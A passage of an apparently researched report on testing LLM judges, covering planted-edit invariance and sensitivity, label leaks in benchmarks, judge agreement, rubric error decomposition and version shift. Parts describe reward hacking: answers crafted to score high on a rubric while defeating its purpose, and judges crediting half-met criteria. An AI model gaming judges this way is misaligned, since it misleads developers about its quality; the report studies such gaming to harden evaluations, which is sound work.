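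Errors in the standard can make a flawed judge score higher than a perfect one. Suppose experts pick the better of two essays 90% of the time. A perfect judge will agree with them on only 90% of pairs. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, but whose errors are independent of theirs, will agree on 82%. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as the experts will agree on 100%. To detect shared mistakes, the foundation needs a second standard that goes wrong for different reasons, such as planted faults, to use alongside the expert ratings.

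### Measuring invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues use planted edits to measure two things about a judge. *Invariance*, or *S*, is how often its verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged. *Sensitivity*, or *R*, is how often its verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct verdict. If *J(x)* is the verdict on a sentence and *J(x′)* is the verdict on the edited version, then

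*S = P(J(x′) = J(x)), for edits that should not matter*

*R = P(J(x′) ≠ J(x)), for edits that should matter*

A good judge scores high on both *S* and *R*. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an *S* of 0 and an *R* of 1. Neither responds to quality, and both average 0.5, as does a judge that picks between two verdicts at random. Requiring a higher average would exclude all three, but it wouldn't show whether a judge that failed was too rigid or too erratic.

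Perfect scores on both *S* and *R* don't guarantee accuracy, because *R* requires only that the verdict change. A judge that called every sound claim exaggerated and every exaggerated claim sound would score 1 on both and always be wrong. A tester also has to compare some of the verdicts with the correct ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so a judge with a very high *S* could have any *R*. They imagine a judge that responds to harmless edits by one random rule and to harmful edits by another, which lets the two numbers vary independently. Real judges don't have separate rules for the two kinds of edit, so *S* and *R* may still be related in them.

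In practice, the pass mark links the two. If a judge scores sentences out of 100, an edit that lowers a score from 74 to 52 changes the verdict when the pass mark is 60 but not when it is 50. A pass mark that few scores cross produces a high *S* and a low *R*. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each one for a graded score and chose pass marks at which every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90.

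One study tested whether LLM judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. It used edited versions of cautious sentences, such as one saying that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Some edits exaggerated the claim by widening it, for example to all basins, or by making it more confident, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Harmless edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality. One language model wrote the edits and another screened them. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided whether either version claimed more than the evidence supported. By majority vote, they confirmed 246 of 288 exaggerating edits and 96 of 190 harmless ones. Seven LLM judges from other model families scored sentences from four domains.

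| Judge | Invariance (*S*) | Sensitivity (*R*) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| **Average** | **0.945** | **0.319** |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should not have mattered and 31.9% of those that should. They responded to exaggeration but missed about two-thirds of it. A tester who measured only invariance would have ranked Llama 4 Scout joint first.

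The invariance figures are probably too high, because Chen and colleagues left out edits that changed a sentence's length, even though length is known to sway LLM judges. They did so because the annotators could not agree on whether those edits were harmless. Some of the low sensitivity may come from the cut-off, since a judge can give the exaggerated sentence a worse score that still falls on the same side of it. GLM's scores allowed only two usable cut-offs. Most of the judges are small, inexpensive models. The experiment also covers only overclaiming in science, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" might still notice that an essay has no evidence.

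The judges detected wider claims more often than more confident ones (38.3% against 26.2%). All seven showed this difference, though for one it was tiny. They detected an added word such as "substantially" only 23.5% of the time, about as rarely as a deleted hedge (21.0%), yet they detected 37.9% of deleted conditions. These results don't fit well with the explanation Chen and colleagues gave before the experiment, when they predicted that judges would miss deletions because a deleted word leaves nothing to see. The cause is still unclear, but if a developer uses one of these judges to grade scientific summaries, someone else should check for missing hedges.

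### When the labels give the answer away

Developers often test a judge on a public set of answer pairs, each with a label for the better answer. Suppose each pair contains one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, with the strong model's answer labelled as better. If the strong model also writes longer answers, a judge can match the labels by picking the longer answer. Even if every label is correct, a high score would not show that the judge can recognise a good answer.

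Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of leak in five public sets. They trained simple programs that could use only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. Four of the sets contain comparisons, where guessing would match 50% of the labels. The programs matched 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in each of two versions of RewardBench, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has separate ratings instead, and the programs did little better than chance on it.

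RewardBench required the better answer in each pair to be no longer than the other, so that judges could not succeed by choosing longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the length clue without removing it, because always choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs. Such clues revealed the better answer least in RM-Bench, which gives each pair three levels of style so that style varies separately from quality.

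A leak doesn't show that a particular judge relies on surface features or that the labels are wrong. Longer answers may often be better because they explain more. For MT-Bench, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether their definition of a leak is incomplete or the voters simply liked length. They go too far in concluding that high agreement with labels is not evidence of a valid evaluation, since agreement far above what the simple programs achieve is still some evidence. They sensibly recommend reporting the programs' score and the level of human agreement next to the judge's score.

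A poor judge can still do well on those three numbers. Suppose a judge matches 80 labels out of 100 and a surface program matches 67. The judge's 80 may include all 67 that the program gets right. In that case it matches only 13 of the other 33, fewer than random guessing would on average. The foundation should therefore look separately at the pairs where surface features point to the wrong answer, such as a good short essay beside a bad long one.

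### Agreement between judges

LLM judges, like human panels, may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement is not a reliable substitute for a good reference standard. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a small example. Under one criterion in HealthBench, a set of health conversations, a reply should pass only if it did not ask the user for more information. Two judges from different companies passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion but then recorded it as a pass.

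Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether making LLM judges agree more brings their ratings closer to human ratings. Five judges from three companies applied a rubric to a sample of items. A language model that had not seen any human ratings then rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most. For comparison, the same model rewrote an equal number of other parts, chosen at random.

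On SummEval, rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.046 to 0.092. Rewriting random parts had almost no effect, so the increase depended on which parts the model rewrote. But rewriting the disputed parts did not detectably change how closely the judges' ranking matched the experts'. The rank correlation changed by an estimated −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement or a small decline is possible.

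The other two datasets were HealthBench and USR, a set of general conversations. The rewriting did not produce an effect on either dataset that met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. This is weaker evidence than the SummEval result. On HealthBench they rewrote only 5 of 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test items, so even a large effect on those items might not have shown in the total.

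Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting settled ambiguities without any information about what the experts had meant. If a rubric asks for "well-supported" claims, some judges may count sources while others assess their reliability. A rewrite that tells every judge to count sources will increase agreement among the judges, but it will not bring them closer to the experts if the experts cared about reliability. The judges' disagreement can show which phrase is ambiguous, and the foundation can then ask its experts what the phrase should mean.

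*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more LLM judges agree with each other than with people. In one of its two datasets, three people and five LLM judges rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters. Only the task quality rubric had requirements that a rater could verify.

| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
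|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the last two rubrics, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they correlated with people only 58% and 66% as strongly as people correlated with each other. On task quality, the figure was 88%. One explanation is that judges and people respond to the same facts when there are facts to check, and otherwise each group follows its own preferences. However, the comparison depends on a single verifiable rubric, and the gap varied by language, from large in Bengali to nearly absent in Telugu.

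The human ratings may be wrong. The three people could share a prejudice that the judges lack, and the correlations would look the same. The table shows only that agreement among the judges is a poor guide to their agreement with people, not that the judges are wrong about quality.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show how easily a tester can make judges look too good. The average of three people's ratings is a steadier target than one person's. On task quality, comparing the judges with that average instead of with individuals raises their correlation from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between people. For a fair comparison, the researchers compared both the judge's ratings and one person's ratings with the average of the other two people's.

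They express the results as angles, by treating each set of scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension for every item. If *r* is the correlation between two sets of scores, the angle is

*θ = arccos |r|*

An angle of 0° means the scores rise and fall exactly together, and 90° means they are unrelated. The next table converts the average angles back into approximate correlations with the two remaining people.

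| Rubric | One judge | Five judges averaged | One person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On the last two rubrics, averaging five judges closes most of the gap with a single person. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that averaging moves judges towards their own shared opinion, and they extrapolate that no number of similar judges would match one person on these rubrics. For hallucinations, though, the extrapolated limit is about 0.43, against 0.44 for a person, a difference too small to matter in most uses. Comparing five judges with a single person does favour the judges, since people's ratings also improve when averaged.

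The judges' scores matched human scores less closely on the second dataset, of medical advice, where the average correlation was only 0.09. The dataset merges the ratings of 15 people without recording who gave which, so nobody can calculate how well those people agreed. The low correlation may partly reflect noisy human ratings.

### A good answer to the wrong question

Sometimes a judge follows its instructions, but the instructions describe something other than the quality researchers want to measure. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this mistake in his own work. He had built teams of three AI agents to plan a trip and deliberately given the booking agent the wrong destination. In some trials the agents worked without exchanging messages, and in others each agent saw everything its teammates wrote. An LLM judge then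 compared each agent's output with six facts about the trip and flagged any it contradicted.

When the agents shared their outputs, the proportion of facts flagged rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues concluded that the booking agent's error had spread to its teammates. He had reached the same conclusion from earlier runs in a June 2026 preprint. But the judge was told to flag any incompatible statement, so it flagged statements even when the agent was correctly pointing out a mistake. An agent might write, for example, that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona.

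Rodrigues had three judges from other model families re-score the saved outputs. This time they had to distinguish a wrong value that an agent asserted from one that it attributed to another source. The effect of sharing messages is the sum of the two:

*change in mentions = change in assertions + change in attributions*

With the re-scored outputs, this is 0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204. Nearly the whole increase therefore came from agents reporting what a teammate had said. Of the 50 outputs where a teammate could have picked up the wrong destination, the majority label was attribution for 49 and a correct destination for one.

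A more capable judge would not have solved the problem. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, as the original judge had, the new judges' results still showed most of the original increase. More trials would not have helped either. Random mistakes tend to cancel out between two groups, but this mistake always inflated the score of the agents that saw one another's messages, because they had more errors to report.

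Rodrigues has withdrawn the claim that errors spread. He can't re-score the June runs because the agents' outputs were not saved. The re-scored trials don't prove that sharing messages is harmless. Only ten of them used full sharing, no person has yet checked the new labels, and teams built on another model adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. In a later set of trials, asserted errors fell when Rodrigues counted only those both judges found, but rose slightly when he counted those either judge found.

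The foundation could make the same mistake by telling its judge to deduct marks for every false figure. An essay that quotes the invented shipping figures to expose them would then lose marks for its best passage. The foundation can check for this problem before the contest with a planted pair of essays, one that relies on the figures and one that quotes and refutes them. The judge should penalise the first and give the second full credit.

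### Cases on which experts disagree

A judge's disagreement with an expert means little if other experts disagree with that expert just as often. In Mukherjee and colleagues' first dataset, two people's scores for hallucinations had a correlation of only 0.364, so nobody should expect a judge to match one person closely. Han and Kim note that physicians' limited agreement restricts what any judge can achieve on HealthBench.

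Even careful experts can disagree when their instructions are ambiguous. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, one edit changed "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", and the annotators had to say whether additions like this made a sentence claim more. In a batch of 46 such sentences, one annotator said yes 32 times, and the other two almost never did. That annotator agreed with the others on most other edits, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The instructions hadn't settled whether a more precise description counts as a larger claim. A majority vote would have marked the minority's reading as an error, and any judge that shared it would have lost points. Chen and colleagues dropped this type of edit instead.

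If experts disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, the tester can rewrite the instructions and ask them again. If one expert missed something, such as a false date, pointing it out may resolve the disagreement. Neither remedy works when experts value different things, as with the critics who split over a bold, uneven essay and a modest, polished one. Marking the judge right or wrong on such a pair only measures whether it agrees with the majority.

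Reporting such pairs separately limits what a tester can claim. Suppose ten experts compare 100 pairs of essays and reach a clear verdict on 70, and the judge agrees with them on 63 of those. The foundation can say the judge is right on 90% of clear cases, but it can't apply that figure to the whole contest, where the judge will give equally definite verdicts on pairs like the other 30. Omitting contested cases without saying so makes a judge look more widely useful than it is. In their comparison with physicians, Han and Kim state that they excluded the items on which the physicians tied.

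Mukherjee and colleagues propose predicting where LLM judges will do badly from human ratings alone. They calculate how many separate patterns three people's scores contain:

*d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)*

Each *λ* is the amount of variation along one independent pattern. The result is 1 when the three people's scores rise and fall exactly together, and 3 when they are unrelated and equally varied. It was about 2.1 for task quality and 2.4 for the other two rubrics, where the judges did worse.

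This number adds little to a simpler one, the correlation between people's scores. If three people's scores vary equally and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the formula reduces to 3 / (1 + 2*r*²). Correlations of 0.474 and 0.36, close to those in the first table, give 2.07 and 2.38. The foundation could therefore just measure how well its experts agree and be most cautious about the judge where they agree least. This is only a rough guide, since *d* did not predict which of the subjective cases would be worse.

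### Screening judges without a reference standard

Experts' time is expensive, so it makes sense to discard unsuitable judges before asking experts for ratings. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this and tried it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five LLM judges scored the coach's answers on seven measures. Three were models that a college could run on its own computers, and two were commercial.

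The first check is for missing scores, scores outside the permitted range, and judges that give every answer the same score. These faults are enough to reject or repair a judge, whatever the correct scores are. DeShong and colleagues also found that some of the scored answers were cut off, which could have made one version of the coach look worse than it was.

Another check is whether a judge favours answers from its own family of models. The researchers measured how much higher a judge scored its own family's answers than the other family's, and compared this gap with a control judge's, because one family's answers may really be better. No judge met their criterion for bias. They also compared the two versions of the coach separately under each judge. One version led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but its lead was not clear enough on any measure to satisfy their rule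 for choosing it.

The procedure also compares the local judges with the two commercial ones, keeping a local judge for a given measure if its agreement with them is not detectably different from their agreement with each other. Two local judges met this standard on six of the seven measures. This check is much less informative than the search for unusable scores. It would reject a local judge that was more accurate than both commercial ones, and it could keep one that shared their mistakes. A small sample also makes a judge more likely to pass, because real differences are harder to detect. DeShong and colleagues say that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, and that none of these stages shows whether a judge is accurate.

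A few obvious cases can provide a minimal test of accuracy without experts. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim wrote 30 items, half clearly good and half clearly bad, and required every judge to score the good ones higher. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, failed when set to do no reasoning before it answered. Han and Kim raised its reasoning setting by one step and kept the model in the panel. The foundation could run the same test with complete essays and copies that have half their pages missing. A judge that fails this test is useless, but one that passes may still be unable to tell which of two good essays is better.

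DeShong and colleagues propose a final stage for the remaining judges but have not yet carried it out. Experts would grade the answers without seeing any judge's scores, and a judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Hiding the scores matters because an expert who has just seen an 88 may give a similar score, as the hurried essay judge did after hearing a colleague's 95.

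## Scoring both tests on the same items

Suppose the foundation runs both kinds of test on an LLM judge and finds that it followed the procedure in 80% of comparisons and picked the better essay in 75%. These averages don't show whether the judge was right more often when it followed the procedure, and the foundation needs to know that before deciding what to repair.

### Two judges with the same averages

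The numbers in this table are invented. Two judges each compare 200 pairs of essays. Each follows the procedure in 160 comparisons and picks the better essay in 150.

| | Judge A right | Judge A wrong | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the procedure | 120 | 40 | 140 | 20 |
| Did not follow it | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Judge A is right 75% of the time whether or not it follows the procedure. Judge B is right 87.5% of the time when it follows the procedure and 25% of the time when it doesn't.

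A record of how Judge B worked would therefore be useful, because the foundation could keep the 160 verdicts that followed the procedure and give the other 40 pairs to a person. If that person picks the better essay 90% of the time, about 176 of the 200 verdicts will be right. The same arrangement with Judge A gives about 156, no more than handing over 40 pairs at random.

The two averages don't show whether a judge is more accurate when it follows the procedure. If it follows the procedure on 160 of 200 pairs and is right on 150 of the 200, its accuracy on the 40 pairs where it didn't follow the procedure could be anything from 0% to 100%.

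Judge B's 25% is worse than chance, so something is pushing it towards the weaker essay. It may, for example, be choosing the longer essay in pairs where that essay is worse. But making it follow the procedure every time might not raise its accuracy to 87.5%, because the 40 pairs could be harder, perhaps because very long essays both distract the judge from the rubric and make faults harder to spot. To find out, the foundation could rerun those pairs both in the old format and in a stricter one, such as requiring notes on every criterion before the verdict.

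To make this table, the foundation must know whether the judge followed the procedure on each pair. Swapping the essays or reversing the scale exposes only some departures from it. A more direct check is to compare the judge's mark with the mark the rubric requires.

### Application error and specification error

Let *J* be the mark the judge gives, *F* the mark that faithful use of the rubric would give, and *Q* the essay's quality on the same scale. Then

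*J − Q = (J − F) + (F − Q)*

The gap *J − F* is the *application error*, and *F − Q* is the *specification error*. Suppose the river-port history deserves 62 (*Q*), but a judge that applied the rubric perfectly, including the ban on looking things up, would give it 88 (*F*). If the LLM judge gives it 91 (*J*), the application error is 3 points and the specification error is 26. Making the judge follow its instructions better would remove only the 3 points of application error.

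Across many essays, positive and negative errors can cancel, so testers usually square the errors before averaging them:

*mean (J − Q)² = mean (J − F)² + mean (F − Q)² + 2 × mean [(J − F)(F − Q)]*

The last part, the *cross term*, is positive when the two errors tend to push a mark in the same direction and negative when they tend to push it in opposite directions. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and at least one of them averages zero.

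Suppose a rubric, applied faithfully, gives long essays two points too many and short essays two points too few. For four essays, alternating between long and short, *F − Q* is +2, −2, +2 and −2. The table shows four judges that use this rubric.

| Judge | *J − F* | *J − Q* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Follows the rubric exactly | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 4 |
| Partly offsets the rubric's fault | −1, +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 |
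| Makes unrelated errors | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +3, −1, +1, −3 | 5 |
| Adds to the rubric's fault | +1, −1, +1, −1 | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 9 |

The last three judges all depart from the rubric by one point on every essay, yet their mean squared errors are 1, 5 and 9. For the judge that partly offsets the rubric's fault, the sum is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. Training that judge to follow the rubric exactly would raise its mean squared error from 1 to 4. Some of Sadler's university markers were in a similar position when they changed their marks for individual criteria to match their overall impression.

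Repairing only the rubric wouldn't help either. If *F* equalled *Q* but the judge kept making its old adjustments, those adjustments would be mistakes and the mean squared error would still be 1. The foundation has to repair both the rubric and the judge to bring the error to zero.

Application error can occur even when a judge notices what matters. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares LLM judges' marks for mathematics solutions with experts' marks. The experts consistently required the steps listed in the rubric, while the judge tended to be generous when a solution looked plausible or reached the right answer. In two of the examples, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another failure, in which a judge credits an answer with meeting a two-part criterion when the answer meets only one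 part.

### Estimating the two missing marks

The foundation can read *J* from the judge's output, but it has to estimate *F* and *Q*.

One way to estimate *F* is to train people to apply the rubric exactly as written, even if they disagree with it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected labels made this way for 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with a research report or a record of a coding session. Hired annotators and a separate internal group independently decided whether the work met the criterion. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers rechecked the rest against the evidence.

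The best LLM judge on the research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and a different judge was best on the coding records, with 89.4%. Humans scored 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best judges applied these criteria about as well as people did. However, Peng and colleagues had first removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and *F* has no single value for such criteria. An example is a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given.

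Reference standards such as archive checks and expert ratings can supply estimates of *Q*. Different people should provide *F* and *Q*, because a marker who has just applied the rubric may find it hard to forget the result.

Experts' marks can represent either *F* or *Q*, depending on what the experts were doing. In *RealMath-Eval*, they were applying the rubric, so the judges' mean squared error against their marks measures application error. On 224 solutions written by language models, that error ranged from 1.24 for Gemini 3 Pro to 7.12 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the rubric rewarded the wrong steps, a judge could have zero error and still misjudge the solutions.

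Sometimes a tester has *J* and an estimate of *Q* but not *F*. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared automated judges with human raters on nine sets of items. On a set of essays by English learners, the raters gave 36.3% of their marks at the top two levels, while none of the three LLM judges gave more than 4.2% there. The judges may have applied the criteria too harshly. But the raters used the original instructions and the judges used the researchers' version, which may have left out conventions that the raters knew.

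Comparing the judges with one another didn't show what caused their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without reasons. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes, the LLM judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, against about 50% if their errors had been independent. All of them had read the same criteria, so either a gap in the criteria or similar training could explain the agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the same text to untrained human readers to estimate *F*. If the readers also marked low, the text would be the likely cause, whereas if they marked like the raters, the judges would more likely be at fault.

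### What errors in the estimates do

A mistaken estimate of *F* can make a good judge and a good rubric both look faulty. If *J*, *F* and *Q* are equal on every essay, but the estimate of *F* is always one point too high or too low, the measured application error and specification error will each have a mean square of 1, and the cross term will be −2. The total is correctly zero, but the judge appears to be cancelling the faults of a bad rubric. More generally, random error with variance *v* in the estimate of *F* adds *v* to both mean squared errors and subtracts 2*v* from the cross term.

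The foundation can avoid this if two people estimate *F* independently. If their estimates are *F₁* and *F₂*, it can replace the squares with products:

*application error = mean [(J − F₁)(J − F₂)]*

*specification error = mean [(F₁ − Q)(F₂ − Q)]*

*cross term = 2 × mean [(J − F₁)(F₂ − Q)]*

Random mistakes by the two people then cancel on average. Shared mistakes don't, so the two should not confer first.

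Errors in *Q* don't affect the application error, because *Q* doesn't appear in *J − F*. Random errors in *Q* increase the specification error and can lead the foundation to rewrite a sound rubric. Even rounding can matter. Nearly half of the raters' average marks for the learners' essays fell exactly halfway between two levels. When Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, a classifier called the Decider marked 0.46 of a level too low on average, but when they rounded them down, its average error was close to zero.

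Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, found more serious errors in a reference standard. They study specification error by changing the rubric while keeping the same judge. In their invented example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, which will be wrong as soon as someone edits the sheet. If the rubric checks only the label and the numbers, a faithful judge gives both attempts full marks. The gap is obvious to anyone who compares the attempts, though the rubric looks complete by itself.

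On 259 real spreadsheet tasks, the judge passed 29.5% of wrong outputs with the *RubricCraft* rubrics and 42.6% with rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. Lower specification error may not explain the whole difference, because clearer criteria are also easier to apply. Unlike the model, the program that wrote the *RubricCraft* rubrics also had access to the changes that the reference solution made to the spreadsheet.

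Hasanbeig and colleagues then revised some rubrics using attempts by three different models. AI reviewers examined 19 of these revisions and concluded that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the tasks. These were tasks where the attempts had exposed a problem, so reference solutions in general are probably wrong much less often. But some of the outputs that the judge passed and that were counted as wrong may have been right.

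They also found that marks depended on what the judge could see. The submitted spreadsheets had no calculated values saved in them. When the judge read these files directly, it passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong outputs, compared with 29.5% to 35.2% when the values were filled in. If a judge departs from *F*, improving the files it reads may therefore help more than improving its instructions.

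### Legal reasoning and correct forecasts

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) scored reasoning and accuracy on the same cases. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the Court had found a violation. The model was predicting rulings rather than grading work, but the design would suit a test of an LLM judge.

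The Court asks whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary. One prompt omitted these steps, another gave an expert's description of them, and a third had the model derive them from the Court's official guide. Three law students rated how fully each assessment covered each step. The table gives their average ratings.

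| Prompt | Steps present | Reasoning, out of 5 | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steps given | 96% | 3.95 | 0.82 |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| Steps from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always predicting a violation | – | – | 0.77 |

The expert's steps raised the reasoning score by half a point, but the forecasts were no more accurate than predicting a violation every time. The prompt without steps beat that baseline by one case. Across 60 individual assessments, Raina and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the reasoning score and a correct forecast. The reasoning score averaged 4.27 when the forecast was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

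The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the quality of the reasoning carries essentially no signal about whether a forecast is correct. Even if the 60 assessments had covered 60 independent cases, a correlation of 0.08 would be compatible with true values from about −0.18 to 0.33. They covered only 22 cases, so the range should be wider. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22, which left only five on which a good forecaster could do better than always predicting a violation. The students' ratings were usually within a point of one another, but most were 4 or 5, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy would hide a moderate relationship.

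Some forecasts may also have failed because the model lacked information. In a case against Türkiye, the Court accepted that the interference had a legal basis because neither side disputed it. The model didn't have the parties' submissions and leaned towards finding the interference unlawful. Still, the study shows that nobody could have inferred the half-point difference in reasoning from these accuracy figures.

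### Four scores for a rubric

An audit can also give a rubric several separate scores. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits general rubrics, which are meant for many different requests. It scores their structure (for example, whether each criterion covers one behaviour), reliability, fit to human preferences and resistance to gaming.

Their measure of gaming is the *Verified Fool Rate*. One language model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, such as a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. The judge marks each answer out of 10. Another model, which isn't shown the marks, decides which of the high-scoring answers are exploits. The rate is the share of all attempts that score at least 7 and are found to be exploits.

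The table shows three existing methods of producing rubrics and three versions of Roy and colleagues' own.

| Rubric source | Structure, out of 5 | Agreement between judges | Match with human preferences | Fool rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
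| PReMISE, repaired for preferences | 3.83 | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, repaired for gaming | 4.39 | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No source of rubrics is best on everything. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed well but were easy to fool, while judges using Auto-Rubric's agreed much less but were harder to fool. AgentEval's rubrics did well on both measures, so high agreement doesn't have to make judges easy to fool.

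Each repair mainly improved the score it targeted. To improve the match with preferences, Roy and colleagues dropped criteria on which people's preferred answer didn't usually score higher. To reduce gaming, they rewrote criteria, for instance by adding what not to reward, and accepted a change only if agreement between judges stayed high enough. The rewriting left the match with preferences almost unchanged, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed that the fool rate fell by ten points.

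These fool rates are approximate. A majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported, and a cleverer attacker might find more exploits. The scores also come from different material. Roy and colleagues measured agreement on 500 pairs, preferences on another 3,000, and gaming on answers written for the purpose, so their table can't show whether judges disagree most on the pairs they get wrong, just as the two averages couldn't distinguish Judge A from Judge B.

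### A protocol for testing both

Before collecting any marks, the foundation should fix the rubric, the judge's exact version and settings, and the judge's input files. It should also choose the essays, decide how to treat ties, and set the size of error that will trigger a repair. If the judge also writes the rubric, it should do so in a separate step. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a model that writes and applies criteria in the same step tailors them to the work it is judging. The people who estimate *F* and *Q* should not see the judge's marks. The foundation should hold back some essays until after any repair, because a rubric rewritten around 50 essays will probably perform better on those 50 than on new ones.

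The judge should mark each essay several times, under more than one wording of the instructions. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, reduced the randomness in one model's output and found that its repeated verdicts became far more consistent. But the effect of the wording on its verdicts rose nearly fivefold, which repeating a single prompt would not have shown.

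The report should give the four counts for each judge, as in the table for Judges A and B, with their uncertainty. For example, Judge B was right on 10 of the 40 pairs where it broke the procedure, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 40%. The report should also give the application error, the specification error, the cross term, and how well people agreed on *F* and on *Q*. It should list contested essays separately. If the foundation used planted edits, it should report invariance and sensitivity together, as Chen and colleagues do.

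The pattern of results then suggests what to repair.

| Pattern | Repair |
|---|---|
| *J* is far from *F*, and *F* is close to *Q* | Check what the judge can see, then change its instructions or the model |
| *J* is close to *F*, and *F* is far from *Q* | Rewrite the rubric or the rules around it |
| Both errors are large and have opposite signs | Repair the rubric and the judge together, and test them together |
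| Both errors are large and have the same sign | Repair either one first, since each repair should help |
| *J* changes between identical runs | Average several runs, or use a steadier judge |
| Trained people disagree about *F* | Clarify the criterion before blaming the judge |
| Experts still disagree about *Q* after discussion | Leave the judge alone and claim no accuracy on those essays |

The foundation should repeat the test whenever the model changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of older and newer models score the same research proposals. They recommend adjusting the scale if the new judge is only more generous or more severe. If it ranks the proposals differently, they recommend rescoring everything with the new judge, because no adjustment will recover the old ranking. If it can no longer tell proposals apart, they recommend not deploying it.

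A new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so someone who read only the comments would have thought it was working. Zhang and Yang could detect problems like this with about 200 calls to the model on a small fixed set of proposals. But that set can exaggerate a change. A new Gemma model looked clearly stricter on it but only slightly stricter, if at all, on the wider pool. The foundation's fixed set should therefore include ordinary entries chosen at random as well as essays picked for being clearly good or bad.

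## What happens when a model is trained on the score

When a policy is trained on a judge's scores, its answers change in response to them, unlike the essays in a fixed test set. If the judge scores one answer above the others to the same question, training makes similar answers more probable, whether or not the judge was right. The judge may soon be scoring answers unlike any in its test set.

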